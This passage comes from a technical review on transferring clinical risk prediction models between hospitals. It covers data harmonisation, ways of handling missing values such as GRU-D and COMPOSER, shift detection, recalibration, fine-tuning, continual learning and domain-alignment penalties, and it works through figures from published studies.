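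Pike used the same switch with matched variables, training on 12,518 CareVue patients and testing on 7,762 MetaVision patients. Trajectories and observation patterns both improved the predictions, much as they did for the later Boston patients. Observation patterns therefore seem to remain useful when a hospital changes software, as long as the codes are matched, so local habits of care are a more likely reason they fail at other hospitals. Matching the codes is slow, and the groups that Nestor and colleagues built apply only to MIMIC. They expected that a hospital with another system would need clinicians to create new ones.

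## Preparing records charted at different rates

Before a model from one hospital can score patients at another, someone must convert the new hospital's records into the table format the model takes as input. This means matching variables and units, choosing a time step, filling gaps, and deciding whether to include inputs that mark missing values. Each step affects how much charting differences distort the model's predictions, even though the model itself stays the same.

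### Matching variables, units and codes

Harmonisation means giving the same measurement the same name, unit and definition in every dataset. Tranchellini and colleagues mapped the raw variables of HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU onto 48 shared ones, converted the units, capped physiologically implausible values and applied one sepsis rule to all three. Large differences remained when they compared the databases in pairs, using each variable's mean, variance, minimum and maximum for every stay. Depending on the pair, 18 to 29 of the 48 variables differed significantly on all four statistics.

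With tens of thousands of stays, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more. Cohen's d measures size by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, and researchers usually treat 0.5 as the threshold for a medium difference. The two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, had more statistically significant differences than any other pair (29), but medium or large differences in only seven variables. HiRID, from Switzerland, had medium or large differences from MIMIC-IV in 18 variables and from eICU in 16.

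Some of these gaps may come from conversion errors rather than differences between patients. Band neutrophils, immature white blood cells that the bone marrow releases during infection, ranged from 0% to 100% in one database and from 0% to 10% in the others. Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that one laboratory may report bands as a percentage of white cells and another as an absolute count, but they didn't trace the cause or correct the values.

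Suppose a patient has 12 billion white cells per litre, of which 8% are bands. A hospital that reports percentages stores 8, and one that reports counts stores 0.96. A model trained on percentages would read 0.96 as almost no bands. Converting the count back to a percentage is easy if the white cell count from the same sample is available. But if the values stop at 10% because software cut off higher ones, no conversion can restore them. The numbers alone don't show whether a hospital reports counts or cuts off high percentages, so someone has to ask the laboratory.

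### A common time grid

Developers usually divide each stay into equal windows so that every patient's record has the same layout. Khoshnevisan and Chi used 30-minute windows, which gives 48 a day. Vital signs were recorded every 44 minutes on average at Mayo Clinic, enough to fill at most about 33 windows, and every 244 minutes at Christiana Care, enough to fill about 6. If the software then carries the last value forward, records from both hospitals have 48 blood pressures a day, but about 15 are copies at Mayo and about 42 at Christiana Care.

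The copies also change how a patient's decline appears in the data. If blood pressure falls steadily by 5 mm Hg an hour, Mayo's table shows it falling by about 4 at each new reading, while Christiana's shows it staying constant for about eight windows and then falling by 20 in a single step. A model trained at Mayo could mistake that step for a sudden collapse.

A coarser grid makes the difference in charting rates less visible but doesn't remove it. With four-hour windows, Christiana has a single reading in nearly every window while Mayo has five or six, so Mayo's maximums would still tend to be higher. Developers could thin Mayo's readings to one every four hours, which would make the two tables more alike but discard most of Mayo's detail.

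### Filling the gaps

Each way of handling an empty window relies on an assumption that may hold at one hospital and not at the other.

| Method | What goes into the model | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying forward | The patient's last value | The value has changed little since |
| Average filling | The average of the training patients | Unmeasured patients resemble measured ones |
| Imputation by a model | An estimate from the patient's other values | The record contains whatever decided who got measured |
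| Missing-value mask | A 0/1 flag beside the value | A missing value means the same at both hospitals |

Many developers limit how long a value can be carried forward. Khoshnevisan and Chi used limits of eight hours for vital signs and 24 for laboratory values, while a sepsis model for children described in *Dynamic Transitions of Pediatric Sepsis* used 24 and 48 hours, respectively. If laboratory tests came evenly at each system's average interval (38 hours at Mayo, just under 48 at Christiana), a 48-hour limit would leave no gaps at either, but the values in use at Christiana would be a day old on average. A 24-hour limit would replace values older than that with averages that don't come from the patient.

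A mask shows the model which values were measured and which were copied, but it also shows how often the hospital charts. On an hourly grid with evenly spaced readings, every hour at Mayo would have a vital sign, while three in four hours at Christiana would be flagged as missing. A model trained at Mayo would have seen flagged hours only when something unusual was happening.

A mask's meaning can also change within one hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) covers models that predict central-line bloodstream infections at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Staff there rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the predictors, after 2017, so most later patients had no value for it. A model trained on earlier records with a mask for ciclosporin would have treated this change in ordering as information about the patient.

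### GRU-D and fading values

Carrying a value forward treats it as fully current until the time limit, and then as worthless. A model can instead reduce the influence of a value gradually as it ages. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, introduced GRU-D, a recurrent network that does this. When a variable is missing, the network uses

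value = γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × training average,

where γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b)) and δ is the time since the last reading. Training sets w and b separately for each variable, so a fast-changing one can fade sooner than a slow one. GRU-D also fades its own internal memory of the patient in a similar way, and it takes the masks as direct inputs.

Suppose w is 0.1 per hour, b is zero, the patient's last mean arterial pressure was 60 mm Hg, and the training average is 80. Just before the next reading, the network would use about 61 at Mayo's charting rate and 67 at Christiana's. The fading would therefore move a dangerously low reading at Christiana above the 65 that doctors aim for in septic shock. That estimate is reasonable if pressures usually recover within four hours, but not for a patient who is getting worse.

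Che and colleagues tested the network on predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, using MIMIC-III and a smaller public collection of intensive care records from PhysioNet.

| How the network handled gaps | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| Training average, masks and time since last reading | 0.838 | 0.816 |
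| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

Adding masks that mark missing values and the times since each variable was last measured improved predictions in MIMIC-III but not in PhysioNet, while GRU-D did best in both. Each network was trained and tested on the same database, so the results don't show how well it transfers. GRU-D may well transfer poorly because it is designed to use observation patterns, which can differ between hospitals.

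*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) presents a network that predicts a patient's survival, when the next measurement will come, and which values will be missing. It predicted deaths in MIMIC-III better than models that ignored observation patterns, and it was more robust when those patterns changed. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital, so the test doesn't show how well the network would work with another hospital's staff and patients.

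### COMPOSER's input layer

COMPOSER takes the opposite approach and tries to keep the model from learning how often staff measure. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, trained it to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead on patients at the University of California San Diego. Software converts each variable so that zero is the training average, carries the last value forward until a new one arrives, and fills any remaining gaps with the average. An input layer then multiplies each value by a factor that depends on its age, δ, in hours:

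f = 2 / (1 + exp(α²δ/24))

Training sets α separately for each variable. With α at its starting value of 1, the factor is 1 for a new reading, 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days. A creatinine reading two standard deviations above average would count as about 1.1 standard deviations above average a day later.

In COMPOSER, this layer uses the age of a value only to set the factor that multiplies it. If the network received the time since the last lactate test as a separate input, it could learn that a recent test means a doctor was worried, even when the result is normal. But a lactate at the training average is scaled to zero, so it remains zero after multiplication whether the test was ten minutes or ten hours ago.

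The protection is only partial, because an abnormal value shrinks less at a hospital that repeats tests often, so the same patient can look sicker there. The effect is small for vital signs. With α at 1, the factor falls only to 0.98 between readings at Mayo and to 0.92 at Christiana. For laboratory values, it falls to 0.34 at Mayo and 0.24 at Christiana. Leaving out masks also means the network can't tell a patient with an average lactate from one who was never tested.

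Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model without retraining at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, using alert thresholds set in San Diego.

| | San Diego ICU | Emory ICU | San Diego emergency | Emory emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Share of septic hours flagged | 80.1% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 38.0% | 24.3% | 20.1% | 13.4% |

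The AUROC held up well. It isn't comparable with most others, though, because the researchers silenced the model for six hours after each alarm and counted alarms up to 48 hours before sepsis as correct. Positive predictive value fell partly because sepsis is rarer at Emory.

An ordinary neural network with the same number of inputs scored 0.910 in both Emory units. COMPOSER scored 0.015 higher in intensive care and 0.028 higher in the emergency department. It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from the input layer, because COMPOSER also doesn't score unfamiliar patients, and it left out 14% to 25% of hours.

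The researchers also report 85% fewer false alarms than with the ordinary network in Emory's ICU (0.043 per patient-hour, against 0.296), yet the share of correct alerts was almost the same (24.3% against 23.0%). These results can't both be true if the two models caught similar numbers of septic hours and the researchers counted alarms the same way, so the 85% is hard to interpret.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER in live use, with data arriving every hour. The developers again chose a threshold for 80% sensitivity and cite a positive predictive value of 20.1%. That figure matches the one for San Diego emergency patients in the 2021 study. A hospital like Emory should expect a smaller share of its alerts to be correct.

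### When missing values do no harm

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) worked out when a difference in missing values should affect a model in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They assume that the two hospitals have the same kinds of patients with the same risks and differ only in which values are missing. They also assume that values go missing either at random or depending only on variables that are always recorded, such as age.

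If masks record which values are missing, the problem reduces to covariate shift. The probability of an outcome given the recorded values and the mask equals the joint probability of all three, divided by the sum of that joint probability over all outcomes. A hospital's testing habits multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A 75-year-old with a lactate of 3 and no bilirubin result therefore has the same risk at both hospitals, however often each one tests bilirubin.

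The best possible prediction is therefore the same at both hospitals, but a model trained at one may not have learned it. If the source hospital tests lactate only in patients over 70, its records contain no younger patient with a lactate result. The 48 changing inputs also allow about 280 trillion combinations of present and missing values, and any hospital's records include only a tiny fraction of them.

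Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) extended this result in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*. The best prediction stays the same as long as missingness at both hospitals depends only on recorded values. In that case, elaborate imputation isn't necessary in principle, because a flexible model with enough data reaches the best prediction even when missing values are filled with the average.

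If missingness depends on something unrecorded, such as a nurse's worry, the best prediction can differ between hospitals. In experiments on such cases, neither using the missingness nor ignoring it recovered the best prediction, but ignoring it helped most when it was highly informative at the source hospital. That fits Groenwold's simulation, in which a useful flag for missing values became harmful once doctors changed which patients they tested. Ignoring the pattern can reduce accuracy at the source hospital, however. In simulations in *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), the best predictor that used the pattern beat the best one that didn't in three of five scenarios and tied in the other two.

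### Missing values that look like real ones

Masks don't help when the record doesn't show that a value is missing. Zhou and colleagues found that only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 by a regional healthcare provider had a vaccination on record, although at least 75.7% of the region's adults had received a dose. Many of the others had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. A zero in such a field can mean either that the patient is unvaccinated or that nobody recorded the vaccination.

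Suppose 40% of patients at each of two hospitals have diabetes. Their risk of deteriorating is 30%, and everyone else's is 10%. If one hospital records every case, patients without a recorded diagnosis have a 10% risk. If the other records only half the cases, a quarter of the patients without a recorded diagnosis have diabetes, and the group's average risk is 15%. The same record corresponds to different risks at the two hospitals, so this isn't covariate shift, and even a model that was exactly right at the first hospital would underestimate these patients' risk at the second.

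Zhou and colleagues derived a correction for linear models that needs no outcomes from the target hospital. It assumes that each variable goes unrecorded at random, at a fixed rate for each hospital. In an example adapted from theirs, two fields record the same heart rate, one filled in by nurses and the other by the monitor. Heart rate is standardised, an empty field contains zero, and the outcome is a severity score equal to heart rate plus random noise. The source hospital fills the nurse field for 10% of patients and the monitor field for 90%, independently of each other, and the target hospital does the reverse.

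A linear model trained at the source gives the nurse field a weight of 0.11 and the monitor field 0.99. At the target, where the monitor field is mostly empty, it captures only 27% of the variation that heart rate causes in the score. The correction has three steps:

1. Divide the share of non-zero entries at the target by the share at the source. This gives 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the nurse field and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the monitor field.
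2. Multiply the source hospital's average of field × outcome by that ratio. The averages are 0.1 and 0.9, so they become 0.9 and 0.1, which is what the target would show if its outcomes were available.
3. Fit the weights a (nurse) and b (monitor) using the target's own averages of field × field, by solving 0.9a + 0.09b = 0.9 and 0.09a + 0.1b = 0.1.

The solution is a = 0.99 and b = 0.11, and the corrected model captures 90% of the variation. Nobody has to know how often either hospital leaves a field empty, only the ratio in step 1. (The paper's printed formula has a different quantity, one minus that ratio, but the derivation in its appendix uses the ratio itself.)

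In a simulation of this kind, the correction reduced a linear model's squared error from 1.26 to 0.19 times the error from always predicting the average. A boosted-tree model needed no correction because it could use whichever field was filled. In another simulation, with two related but different variables, the corrected linear model had less than half the error of the uncorrected boosted-tree model.

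Zhou and colleagues' other method works with any type of model. It deletes source entries at random until the source records are as sparse as the target's, then trains a model on them, much as Pike did when he retrained on thinned records. This reproduces the target's data only if the target records no variable more often than the source does. A hospital with no target data to match can use *MIRRAMS* (2025), which hides extra values during training to imitate missingness absent from the training data. The resulting models beat existing methods on a range of benchmarks where missingness differed between training and test data.

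### A test on two eICU hospitals

Zhou and colleagues also tried their corrections on real records from two eICU hospitals with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. They trained linear models to predict death within 48 hours and moved them between the hospitals in both directions.

| AUROC | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained on the other hospital, unadapted | 0.593 | 0.576 |
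| Linear correction | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Thinned source records | 0.555 | 0.511 |

The unadapted model had the highest AUROC of the transferred models in both directions. The linear correction's squared error was about three times the unadapted model's, so its predicted risks were much further off.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the two hospitals probably differ in their patients and disease rates as well as their recording, and that doctors choose tests according to how sick a patient is. Both violate the method's assumptions. A correction that treats every difference in recorded frequency as under-reporting will then adjust for real differences too. Thinning had another problem because neither hospital recorded less of everything than the other.

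The data were also a hard test for any method. Even the locally trained models, which served as the benchmark, had a larger squared error than always predicting the average death rate. Zhou and colleagues think their corrections are better suited to a sudden change in clerical practice, such as a new question on an intake form, when the patients stay much the same.

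## Testing, recalibrating and retraining a model on local patients

A hospital that receives a model has its patients' charts from the first day but learns their outcomes later. Where deaths or sepsis cases are rare, recording enough of them to measure the model's accuracy can take months. Until then, the hospital can compare its charts with the source hospital's. Once it has outcomes, it can change the alert threshold, rescale the predicted risks or continue training the model on its own patients.

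### Comparing charts before outcomes are known

A two-sample test measures how much two groups of patients differ and estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large. The simplest version compares one variable at a time. A model with 91 inputs needs 91 tests, and at the usual 5% significance level, four or five of them on average would show a difference between two identical hospitals.

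A classifier test compares hospitals on all the inputs together. As in reweighting, the hospital trains a second model to tell which hospital each record came from, but here it tests that model on records it held back. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the hospitals apart. But a classifier will nearly always succeed when staff chart at different rates. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) found in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* that intensive care staff in the north-eastern United States recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale about once every two hours, compared with once every nine hours in the Midwest. A classifier could separate many of these patients by counting entries alone, which wouldn't show whether the difference harms predictions.

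Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried several detectors on records they had altered on purpose, for instance by adding random noise. The best one ran patients from both groups through a mortality model and compared the model's outputs, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

One measure of the difference between source and target patients is the average similarity of two source patients, plus the average similarity of two target patients, minus twice the average similarity of a source patient and a target patient.

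The result is close to zero if patients resemble those at the other hospital as much as those at their own. Comparing outputs has the advantage that differences in inputs the model hardly uses have little effect on the test.

None of these tests can detect a change in p(y|x), because the inputs and the model's outputs can look the same at both hospitals while the risks differ.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

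Subasri's team used the detector on 2010 to 2020 records of 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. The model was an LSTM that estimated once a day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

The detector flagged a shift when the researchers moved a model from the two community hospitals to the five academic ones, but not when they moved one in the other direction. For patients aged 65 or over, the move to the academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the AUPRC fell by 0.26.

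Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues report in the study's 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, that accuracy fell most for cancer patients, who are much more common at the academic hospitals. The community hospitals' training data included fewer of them. But the five academic hospitals also supplied more than twice as many encounters as the two community hospitals, so the size or variety of the training data could explain why accuracy fell in only one direction. Pike's models showed a similar asymmetry between Boston and the eICU hospitals.

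The detector also flagged changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and clots) one hospital ran. With these changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, although such a switch can change the measured values. In these examples, how often staff tested mattered more than which test they used.

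### Leaving unfamiliar patients unscored

A hospital can also check its patients one at a time. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, does this with a method called conformal prediction:

1. The network compresses the patient's data for the current hour into a short list of numbers.
2. Software compares this list with two reference sets of patient-hours from San Diego, one septic and one not. An hour that resembles few of the others in a set gets a high oddness score.
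3. The p-value for each set is the share of its reference hours that are at least as odd as the new one.
4. If either p-value is above 0.05, the model gives a sepsis score. Otherwise it labels the hour "indeterminate".

Suppose the septic and non-septic sets each hold 1,000 hours. If 30 septic hours and 80 non-septic hours are at least as unusual as the new hour, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08, and the patient gets a score. If only 40 non-septic hours were at least as unusual, the second p-value would be 0.04 and the patient wouldn't get a score.

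In intensive care, Shashikumar and colleagues found that COMPOSER left 25% to 28% of non-septic hours unscored, but only 12% to 14% of septic ones. For a median of 1.1% of septic patients, it scored none of the hours leading up to sepsis. The rates varied little between patient groups, which included San Diego's and Emory's. The researchers suggest that a hospital could track its weekly or monthly rate of unscored hours and retrain the model if the rate changes. That may work for a severe change, but here the rate barely differed between the original hospital and a new one.

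The researchers chose the reference hours partly by how many values were missing, so COMPOSER may reject an ordinary patient with a sparse chart. Rejecting the patient is safer than giving a falsely reassuring low score, but staff still have to decide what to do next, and Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't obvious. COMPOSER's introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths among sepsis patients, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. That figure is for the whole system, so it gives little evidence of what the refusals contributed.

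### Setting a local threshold

The simplest way to use local outcomes is to choose a new alert threshold. COMPOSER's emergency department threshold caught a smaller share of septic hours at Emory than in San Diego. If the target is to catch 80% of septic patients, a hospital finds each one's highest score before onset and sets the threshold at the level that 80% of them reached.

In a sample with 50 septic patients, a threshold set at the 11th-lowest of their scores catches 40 of them, or 80%. This estimate of sensitivity is rough, and the true value could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A hospital with Oregon's sepsis rate of 7.1% would need about 700 encounters to find 50 cases, and one with MetroHealth's rate of 2.2% would need about 2,300.

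A new threshold changes which patients trigger an alert but not their predicted risks. If staff see "40%" for patients whose real risk is 20%, the hospital has to correct the predictions too.

### Recalibration

The standard correction, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, is

logit(p') = a + b logit(p),

where p is the model's predicted risk, p' is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The hospital estimates a and b with a logistic regression that has the local outcome as its target and logit(p) as its only input. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions need no correction.

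The intercept, a, raises or lowers every patient's risk. The earlier correction for a different sepsis rate, which multiplied everyone's odds by 0.29, is the same as setting a to −1.22 and b to 1. The slope, b, changes how spread out the risks are. A slope below 1 means the original predictions were too extreme, which suggests overfitting, according to *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025).

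Suppose the hospital's estimates are a = −1 and b = 0.8.

| Original risk | logit(p) | −1 + 0.8 × logit(p) | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | −3.36 | 3.4% |
| 20% | −1.39 | −2.11 | 10.8% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.68 | 33.7% |

After recalibration, the hospital must lower its alert threshold from 20% to 10.8% to keep flagging the same patients. If it keeps the threshold at 20%, only patients whose originally predicted risk was at least 38% will trigger an alert.

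Recalibration that estimates only two numbers takes far fewer patients than training a model. *MedJev* (2026) tests a model that makes medical predictions without any training on the task. For deaths in hospital, recalibration on 50 labelled patients cut the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.286 to about 0.03, though the starting predictions were very poor and left a lot of room for improvement. With 200 patients, the gap ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across several outcomes.

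Fifty patients may be too few for a rare outcome. If 3% of patients have it, even a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no cases, which would leave the hospital unable to estimate a or b. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, counts samples with no cases as failures. It compares four options using 100 or 500 local patients: no correction, an intercept alone, an intercept and slope, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a straight line. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors, but it requires estimating more values, and even 500 patients would include only about 15 cases at a 3% rate.

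A single correction for the whole hospital can also leave predicted risks wrong for some groups of patients. The kidney injury model trained on veterans overstated risk at Michigan more for women than for men, so a single intercept would probably leave predicted risks too high for women and too low for men. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction* estimates a and b separately for each diagnosis, which requires more data because each group must have enough deaths.

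Recalibration also needs repeating. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2024) trained models at two German hospitals and tested them on data from later years at the same hospitals. The AUROC did not change significantly for sepsis, delirium or acute kidney injury, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The shift was too small to change the estimated benefit of acting on the predictions, but a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed it.

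### Recalibrated models and local models

Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it can't repair a poor ranking or raise the AUROC.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, compared using a model trained at other hospitals with training a new one locally. They used 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals and trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death using data from the first 24 hours. At the other hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, so at one hospital the model predicted almost 80% more deaths than occurred.

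At the largest of the new hospitals, they then set aside 500 patients for testing and added the rest in batches of 200. At each step they recalibrated the imported model and trained a local one on the same patients. The imported model's AUROC stayed at 0.849, as expected. The local model's started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after 2,400 patients. Two other hospitals showed similar patterns.

The imported model came from about 23 hospitals in the same country and the same database, an advantage many imported models wouldn't have. A model from one foreign hospital might rank patients worse, and a local model would then overtake it sooner. Still, the result shows that a hospital with a few thousand stays shouldn't assume its own model will be better.

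### Fine-tuning

If the model ranks patients poorly, the hospital has to change the model. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights, rather than random ones, and continues training on local patients. Developers often freeze some layers, holding their weights fixed, so that training on a small dataset adjusts fewer weights. Epic's version 2 allows a comparable update of its decision trees.

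Alves, Laender and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Prediction of ICU Mortality Risk Using Domain Adaptation*, tested fine-tuning between types of intensive care unit. Their 4,000 patients came from cardiac surgery, coronary, medical and surgical units, which differed in how often staff took each measurement. For each type, they trained a network on the other three and then fine-tuned it on that type. They tried five fine-tuning schemes, which froze different layers or reset them to random weights.

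| AUROC for death in hospital | Trained on that unit type only | Trained on all four, no tuning | Fine-tuned, best scheme for each type | Fine-tuned, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Coronary | 0.769 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.812 |
| Medical | 0.722 | 0.757 | 0.782 | 0.763 |
| Surgical | 0.727 | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.759 | 0.820 | 0.836 | 0.822 |

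Using the other units' data clearly helped, since a coronary model trained on its own unit type had data from only about 370 patients. The case for fine-tuning is weaker, because the average of 0.836 takes the best scheme for each unit type, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance. The best single scheme, which froze the first layer, averaged 0.822, almost the same as the untuned network's 0.820.

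### From Alberta to Boston

*Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction* (2024) examines the amount of local data at which fine-tuning stops being worthwhile. The researchers trained neural networks on 39,317 patients from 15 intensive care units in Alberta, Canada, and adapted them to 31,446 Boston patients in MIMIC-III. They replaced the last hidden layer with a new one, trained only that layer, and then trained the whole network. To imitate smaller hospitals, they used between 1% and 100% of the Boston training data, drawing each smaller subset ten times.

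The results were compared with those of a simple regression and a network that started from random weights. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome and amount of Boston data | Fine-tuned network | Network trained from scratch | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, 1% (about 250 patients) | 0.674 | 0.664 | 0.582 |
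| Acute kidney injury, 10% (about 2,100 patients) | 0.651 | 0.644 | 0.605 |

Fine-tuning performed best in 45 of 56 comparisons across four outcomes, two of which were lengths of stay. With 1% of the data, where fine-tuning might seem most useful, it performed best in only three of eight comparisons and did worse than both alternatives for kidney injury. With 75% or more of the data, the network trained from scratch predicted deaths better than the fine-tuned one.

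The gains over a network trained from scratch were also small, at about 0.01 in both rows of the table. The researchers report them as highly significant, but they calculated significance from 1,000 resamplings of the test patients, which can make even a tiny gap appear highly significant. Logistic regression often had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned network.

The Alberta and Boston patients were very different. Staff had ventilated 87% of the Alberta patients and 52% of the Boston ones, and had given norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to 40% and 11% respectively. Networks adapted better to a new outcome in Alberta than to Boston patients in 55 of 56 comparisons. These comparisons favour Alberta, though, because the networks had already trained on the full set of Alberta patients, even when the researchers simulated a shortage of data.

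The study didn't test the network's calibration, which is probably poor. The researchers balanced the training data so that half the patients had the outcome, whereas 12% of the Boston patients died. A hospital would need to recalibrate such a network before showing its risk estimates to staff.

Sepsis predictions may benefit in the same way. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* reports that starting from an existing model improved predictions in intensive care and reduced the number of records the new hospital needed.

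In Toronto, fine-tuning a model from hospitals of the same type helped at six of the seven hospitals. At the seventh, the best model was one that left out data from one of the other hospitals. According to the preprint, the seventh hospital had a veterans' wing, and its palliative patients were less likely to die in hospital, unlike those at the hospital left out. Another hospital's data can therefore make a model worse when a hospital has an unusual group of patients. Subasri and colleagues also found that the model got steadily worse at the academic hospitals as they added more community patients to the fine-tuning data.

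### Forgetting the first hospital

Fine-tuning a model on new patients can make it less accurate on the patients it was first trained on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the new patients, without penalising new errors on the original ones.

This may not matter to a hospital that uses the model only for its own patients. It matters more to a company that wants to supply one model to many hospitals, because the company would otherwise have to test and maintain a separate version for each.

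In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) trained a sepsis network on patients from San Diego, then Emory, then Grady Hospital in Atlanta, then Boston, and measured how much its performance declined at the earlier hospitals. With ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROC at Emory fell from 0.93 to 0.90 after training on the two later hospitals. In San Diego, the positive predictive value fell from 37% to 31% at the same threshold. A modified method kept the Emory AUROC at 0.93 and raised San Diego's positive predictive value to 39%.

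The modified method combines two techniques. One is replay, which mixes examples from earlier hospitals into the new training data. The other is elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change weights that mattered at earlier hospitals. The network minimises

error on new patients + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how sharply the error on the earlier patients responds to that weight. With λ = 6, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.06 to the total if Fᵢ is 0.5, but only 0.0012 if Fᵢ is 0.01. Training can therefore change the unimportant weights almost freely.

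King and colleagues compared these techniques by training networks on MIMIC-III and then on data from one of four US regions in eICU. They scored each network on both the Boston patients in MIMIC-III and the regional patients, then averaged the two results. The table shows the mean of these averages across the four regions.

| AUROC, average of Boston and the new region | Death in hospital | 25 diagnoses | Death within 24 hours, predicted hourly |
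|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.667 | 0.812 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.853 | 0.670 | 0.817 |
| Replay | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.810 |
| Modified replay and consolidation | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.821 |

Replay helped most with predicting diagnoses, where labels differed widely between hospitals. Coronary artery disease was recorded in 32% of Boston stays and 1.4% of stays in the West, which probably reflects how hospitals assign codes more than how sick their patients are. For hourly prediction of death, the task closest to early warning, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

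A receiving hospital can't tell from these scores which method is best for its own patients, because a higher average could come entirely from performing better on Boston patients after the move. The averages for predicting death in hospital are above the 0.836 that the network scored in Boston before the move, so the regional patients were probably easier to rank by risk.

Replay also requires the new hospital to hold Boston patients' records, and so does King's version of elastic weight consolidation, which uses them to calculate Fᵢ. King and colleagues stored 500 or 3,500 examples, depending on the task. Amrollahi and colleagues instead froze the network's first layer and passed on only its outputs for a sample of patients, along with the weights and their importance. The original records stay at each hospital, but this protects patients' privacy only if nobody can reconstruct their values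 from those outputs.

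## Making two hospitals' data look alike inside the model

A neural network for early warning has an encoder, which turns the patient's chart into a short list of numbers called the internal representation, and a classifier, which turns that list into a risk. If the encoder produced the same kinds of representations for patients in Boston and Bern, a classifier fitted to Boston's outcomes might also work in Bern. Alignment methods try to train such an encoder by adding a penalty to the training error that grows with the difference between the two hospitals' representations, so the encoder learns to leave out whatever reveals where a patient was treated.

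If nurses chart vital signs more often at one hospital than at the other, the encoder can lower the penalty for differences between the hospitals' data by producing similar numbers for densely and sparsely charted patients. But the penalty doesn't separate differences in charting from differences in illness, so if one hospital's patients are sicker, the encoder can also lower it by making them look healthier than they are.

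### Maximum mean discrepancy and correlation alignment

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure Subasri's team used to detect shifts, can also serve as a training penalty. In symbols, it is

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are the representations of two source patients, and t and t′ are those of two target patients. The similarity k is usually Gaussian, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two patients' representations. With σ = 1, identical representations have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls to 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.01 when they are three units apart. Tranchellini and colleagues combine five Gaussians of different widths, so the penalty responds to both small and large differences.

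Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares how the numbers in the representation vary, separately and together. Each hospital has a covariance matrix, C, with the variance of each number on the diagonal and the covariances of pairs elsewhere. The penalty is

CORAL = ‖C_source − C_target‖² / (4d²),

where d is how many numbers the representation has, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries.

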